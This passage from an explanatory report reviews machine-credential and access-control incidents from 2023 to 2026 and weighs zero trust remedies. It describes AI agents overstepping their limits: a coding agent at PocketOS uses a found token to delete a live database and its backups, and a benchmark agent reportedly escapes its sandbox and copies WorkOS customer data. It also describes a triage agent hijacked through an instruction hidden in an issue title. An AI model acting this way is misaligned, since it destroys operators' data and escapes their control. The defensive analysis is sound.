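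Better security can even raise the ratio. A factory that replaced one permanent key with hourly certificates would look far worse in a survey that counted credentials, although a stolen certificate would be useless within the hour. A survey would be more informative if it included questions about how many credentials had no expiry date, how many belonged to programs nobody used any more, and how long the factory took to cancel a credential after learning that it had leaked. Many organisations would have to check their systems before they could answer.

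## Incidents involving machine credentials and access controls

Between 2023 and 2026, weaknesses such as open servers and uncancelled keys, which can exist for years without causing harm, let outsiders read government email, copy data from many companies and take over a controller at a water authority. An AI agent also deleted a company's database using a token it had found. In June 2025, an incident began in the service that was supposed to check requests.

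### A chatbot's tokens

Salesloft, a sales-software company, sells a website chatbot called Drift. The chatbot uses an OAuth token to connect to each customer's Salesforce account, where the customer keeps its sales and support records. In August 2025 a thief used stolen Drift tokens to copy those records. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

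Investigators found that the intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, between March and June, and used it to download code and add a guest user (Salesloft, *Trust Center*). The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took customers' tokens. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The intruder used genuine tokens and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues think the intruder mainly wanted more credentials, because the intruder searched the copied data for passwords and cloud access keys.

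Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, published a timeline of its own case. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on 12 August and listed every type of record there. Over the next two days, the thief copied some data from support cases, counted the accounts and users, and looked up the limits on API use, which Cloudflare believes was meant to avoid detection. On 17 August, the thief returned from a new IP address and exported the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds.

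Salesloft revoked the tokens three days after that, and Cloudflare learned of the theft another three days later. Cloudflare then searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers had apparently pasted into support requests. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had used them.

Short token lifetimes would have done little to stop the thief, who also had refresh tokens. An alarm on bulk exports would have left about three minutes to act. But by then the thief had been using the token on and off for four and a half days, from an address that Drift doesn't use, and had been listing and counting records in a way that a chatbot presumably never does. A policy engine that checked for either the unfamiliar address or the unusual queries could have ended the session before the thief exported most of the data. Least privilege would also have helped, because a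 chatbot may need to open a support case but has little need to export all of them.

Revocation was also slower and less complete than it appeared on 20 August. On 28 August, investigators confirmed that the thief had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read email from a few Google accounts. Customers who had connected Drift to other products with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves.

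### The same thief at Okta

The thief also tried a stolen token at Okta, an identity-software company that used Drift. The attempts failed because Okta's Salesforce account accepted Drift's token only from approved network addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) calls this the most important control in preventing a breach.

Perimeter security grants access because of location. Zero trust forbids this, but it allows a policy engine to refuse access because of location, as Okta did when it checked the address. A request still needed the token, but it also had to pass the address check.

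Accepting tokens only from approved addresses suits machines better than people, because a program like Drift usually connects from the same few addresses, while an employee may log in from a hotel. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that the control worked again that autumn, when attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another Salesforce partner, in an attack involving more than 200 organisations. The control would not work for the haulier's vehicle, whose address keeps changing, and it might not stop an intruder who could send requests from inside the approved system. The Drift thief had been inside Drift's cloud environment and could perhaps have done this.

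Okta also recommends DPoP, which would have prevented the attacker from using a copied token if Drift had stored its private keys more securely than its tokens.

Few companies limit addresses in this way. Okta's head of security, David Bradbury, told CyberScoop about the blocked attempts. According to the article, setting these limits for API calls is laborious manual work that needs help from every vendor involved. Some vendors don't offer the option.

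### When the signing key is stolen

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged tokens using one of Microsoft's own signing keys, so it did not have to steal a separate token for each customer, as the Drift thief did. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a fault in Microsoft's checks also let it work for business email. The group read mail at about two dozen organisations, including the US State and Commerce Departments, for roughly a month.

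A forged token of this kind has a valid signature, so a policy engine can't detect the forgery by checking the signature repeatedly. Proof of possession doesn't help either, because a forger can write the fingerprint of any key into the token. The State Department caught the intrusion from its mail logs, which showed an unfamiliar program reading messages. Behaviour monitoring therefore detected an intrusion that authentication could not, although it took weeks.

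Storing the key in hardware that never releases it and replacing it regularly would have protected it better. The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft could not establish for certain how the group got it, so it is hard to say which of these measures would have been enough.

### An AI agent that read the wrong message

Cline is an AI coding tool that developers download from npm, a public registry of software packages. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, somebody used a stolen publishing token to release a new version. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the release differed from the previous one only in a short script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source program, on the user's computer. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the token. The altered version had about 4,000 downloads by then, according to figures from the security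 company StepSecurity cited in Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

The compromise traced back to another AI agent, which Cline had used to sort the problem reports, or "issues", that members of the public file on GitHub. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* describes what the researcher Adnan Khan had found. Anyone with a free GitHub account could start the agent by filing an issue, and could take it over with an instruction hidden in the issue's title. The agent had permission to run commands and edit files.

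Cline removed the sorting agent before the February release but didn't cancel the publishing credential that the agent had exposed, according to isotope13's *Cline CLI unauthorized npm publish installs openclaw*. Philip Cummings's access codes similarly still worked after he left his help desk job.

Zero trust would have done little to protect the people who installed the altered version, because it was an official release from the right publisher under the right name. A verifier that took its reference values from Cline's official releases would have accepted it as healthy. The damage was slight only because the thief chose to install a legitimate program.

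Cline's build system now authenticates to npm through OpenID Connect, which should remove the need for a long-lived publishing token like the one the thief stole. The change would help less if the sorting agent ran inside the same build system. A hijacked agent might then be able to request its own publishing token, so sorting and publishing need separate identities.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

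PocketOS makes booking and payment software for car-rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using an AI coding agent (Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6) to work on the company's code. The agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. It used a token it had found, and nobody at PocketOS had realised that the token allowed the deletion. The volume held the company's live database and recent backups, and Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single API call deleted all of it.

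An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS had to rely on a three-month-old backup. Railway later recovered the missing data from separate disaster backups, according to Particle News.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. No outsider was involved. Anthropic had looked for this kind of overstepping in its Siren tests.

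Continuous evaluation could have done almost nothing to prevent this incident, because a trust score falls after bad behaviour and here there was only one bad action. The AEGIS monitor typically took about half a second to detect an attack, by which time Railway would already have received the call. The token's permissions mattered far more. Crane complained that Railway neither asked for confirmation nor limited the token to one environment, so a token created for an ordinary task could also be used to destroy live data.

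Railway has since introduced delayed deletion. This modest change may be the most useful one because it gives others time to act. If a deletion takes effect only after a day, an alarm in the first hour still leaves time to save the database. Similarly, an order for forty bearings could still be stopped if the supplier held it until the afternoon.

### Tools and controllers on the public internet

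WorkOS supplies software infrastructure to developers. On 30 October 2026, its staff noticed an unusually large number of queries to its customer database and traced them to an internal sales tool that was reachable from the public internet. They removed the public access. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that the first confirmed intrusion was on 25 October and that bulk copying began only on the 30th.

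The intruder was an AI agent. A researcher said the agent had been running in a security benchmark, using ARTEX, a framework for testing defences, and had escaped from its sandbox. WorkOS now says it does not think anyone meant harm. It listed four security gaps that let the agent in.

Monitoring for unusual volume worked fairly well at WorkOS, which noticed the bulk copying the day it happened, whereas Cloudflare learned of its own loss from someone else. But WorkOS's alarm came after the agent had taken the records. Putting the tool behind a policy enforcement point would have been the more obvious protection, and it would have applied equally to a criminal, a researcher or a runaway program.

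WorkOS is not purely a case of missing authentication, because a tool that anyone can reach may still require a password. The best-known industrial incident was not purely one either. In November 2023 attackers took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, which had to run a pumping station by hand for a time. CISA warned that controllers of this type were exposed to the internet and often still had the factory password, "1111". The 493 factory servers that Dahlmanns and colleagues could access without logging in are a clearer example of missing authentication, but nobody knows whether anyone has misused them.

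### The check that crashed

On 12 June 2025, Service Control crashed in every Google Cloud region. The program checks API requests against Google Cloud's policies, including quotas, which limit how much each customer may use. Each region runs its own copies, so a fault in one should not affect the others.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from one of Google's customers, reproduces Google's incident report in full. On 29 May, Google added code for a new type of quota check. The code didn't handle errors properly, but Google's gradual rollout didn't reveal this because only a certain kind of policy triggered the code. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, such a policy arrived with some fields blank, and Google's database copied it around the world within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.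 TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* gives Google's early explanation, an invalid automated update.

Google's engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty check everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first. In some of the larger ones, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they shared, and one region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google's public status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers also lost their own monitoring because it ran on Google Cloud.

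The outage affected companies such as OpenAI and Shopify, according to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. Ventrata had trouble taking orders and payments. BTW Media, citing Google's report, notes that infrastructure already running was not directly affected. In the bearing example, a cloud program already processing readings might have carried on, but the agent's next API call would have failed.

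Redundant copies are supposed to prevent this kind of failure, but all of Google's copies used the same faulty policy. Google has promised to roll out such changes gradually and to redesign Service Control so that it fails open, meaning that it lets requests through when one of its checks breaks. Failing open is sensible for a quota check, since the worst result is that some customers use more than their share for an hour, but it would be much riskier for a check on who may read a database.

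### A zero trust product on the same day

Cloudflare sells a zero trust service called Access, which checks who is logging in to a company's applications. Access keeps its policies and users' identities in a data store that relied partly on an outside cloud provider, which also had an outage on 12 June. Cloudflare's *Redesigning Workers KV for increased availability and faster performance* (2025) says that the company had cut back to a single provider earlier in the year. The company knew this was riskier and meant it to be temporary.

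*Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) reports that every identity-based log-in through Access failed for about two and a half hours. Gateway, a Cloudflare product that needs current information about identity and device posture to filter traffic, also failed. Both are designed to fail closed. The emergency override for disconnecting employees' devices from the service was also unavailable because it depended on the same data store.

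The outage affected machines less than people. Programs could still log in with service tokens or mutual TLS, presumably because Access didn't have to look up a user's identity. The outage disabled the checks closest to the zero trust ideal but left the simplest ones working.

During the outage, Cloudflare's engineers began to loosen rules that referred to identity or device posture. They also switched off part of Turnstile, which checks that a website's visitors are human, so that it wouldn't block real people. During that time, someone could have used one valid Turnstile token several times, and an attacker who expected the outage might have exploited the weaker controls.

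### How much time there was to react

The table lists the cases by failure type. Each time runs from the first sign of trouble to the main damage, except for Microsoft and Cline, where it runs to detection or repair.

| Failure type | Case | Time | Continuous evaluation | More direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen credential | Drift tokens at Cloudflare, 2025 | 4½ days | Could have noticed the strange address and ended the session | Tie the token to an address or key |
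| Stolen credential | Cline, 2026 | 8 hours | Could have questioned a release from outside the build system | Cancel exposed credentials; use short-lived ones |
| Compromised issuer | Microsoft, 2023 | About a month | Could notice only odd behaviour, since the tokens passed | Protect signing keys and replace them |
| Misused authority | PocketOS, 2026 | 9 seconds | Too slow | Narrow the token; delay deletion |
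| Missing authentication (partial fit) | WorkOS, 2026 | 5 days | Noticed the bulk copying | Require a log-in; close public access |
| Failed policy service | Google and Cloudflare, 2025 | Seconds | Makes it worse | Introduce rule changes gradually; keep a local fallback |

Continuous evaluation works best against an intruder who looks around before acting, as the Drift thief did. It helps much less when a single valid request does all the damage, and AI agents readily make such requests. A company can gain time by delaying actions that it can't undo.

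Continuous evaluation makes the last type of failure worse because more requests depend on the policy engine. Okta's list of addresses carries much less of this risk because it is a fixed rule that Salesforce applies directly, without calculating a score.

### What companies leave out

These incidents are known only because somebody noticed them. A thief who takes fewer records, or an agent that makes a small unauthorised change, may never appear in a report, so the list probably overrepresents conspicuous failures. Most of the cases also come from cloud companies, which keep detailed logs. A factory whose old controllers record nothing could not have produced a timeline as detailed as Cloudflare's.

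Companies also choose what to disclose about a breach. When Salesloft asked customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift, it did not indicate that anyone had already stolen their tokens, according to Krebs on Security (2025). In September, The Hacker News (2025) counted 22 companies that had confirmed they were affected, about 3 per cent of Google's estimate of 700 or more. CyberScoop reported at the time that Salesloft had not yet explained how the intruder got into its GitHub account or Drift's cloud environment. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot judge whether better checks at Salesloft would have prevented the breach.

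Some accounts of these incidents rely on sources that may be unreliable. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because part of the story comes from the chatbot, and a language model's explanation of its own actions may be invented. WorkOS's account of the escaped agent relies on what the researcher said.

Claims about what would have stopped an attack, including those in the table, are mostly guesses. For example, nobody reran the Drift theft with narrower tokens. An attacker may find a way around a security measure, and the measure may cause everyday problems that incident reports wouldn't mention. The comparison between Okta and Cloudflare comes closest to a test, because the same thief tried the same kind of token against different settings. But the thief had hundreds of easier targets and little reason to keep trying, and Okta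 has a commercial interest because it sells products for this problem.

Defences that work are easy to miss. Okta discovered the blocked attempts only when it searched its logs after hearing about Drift.
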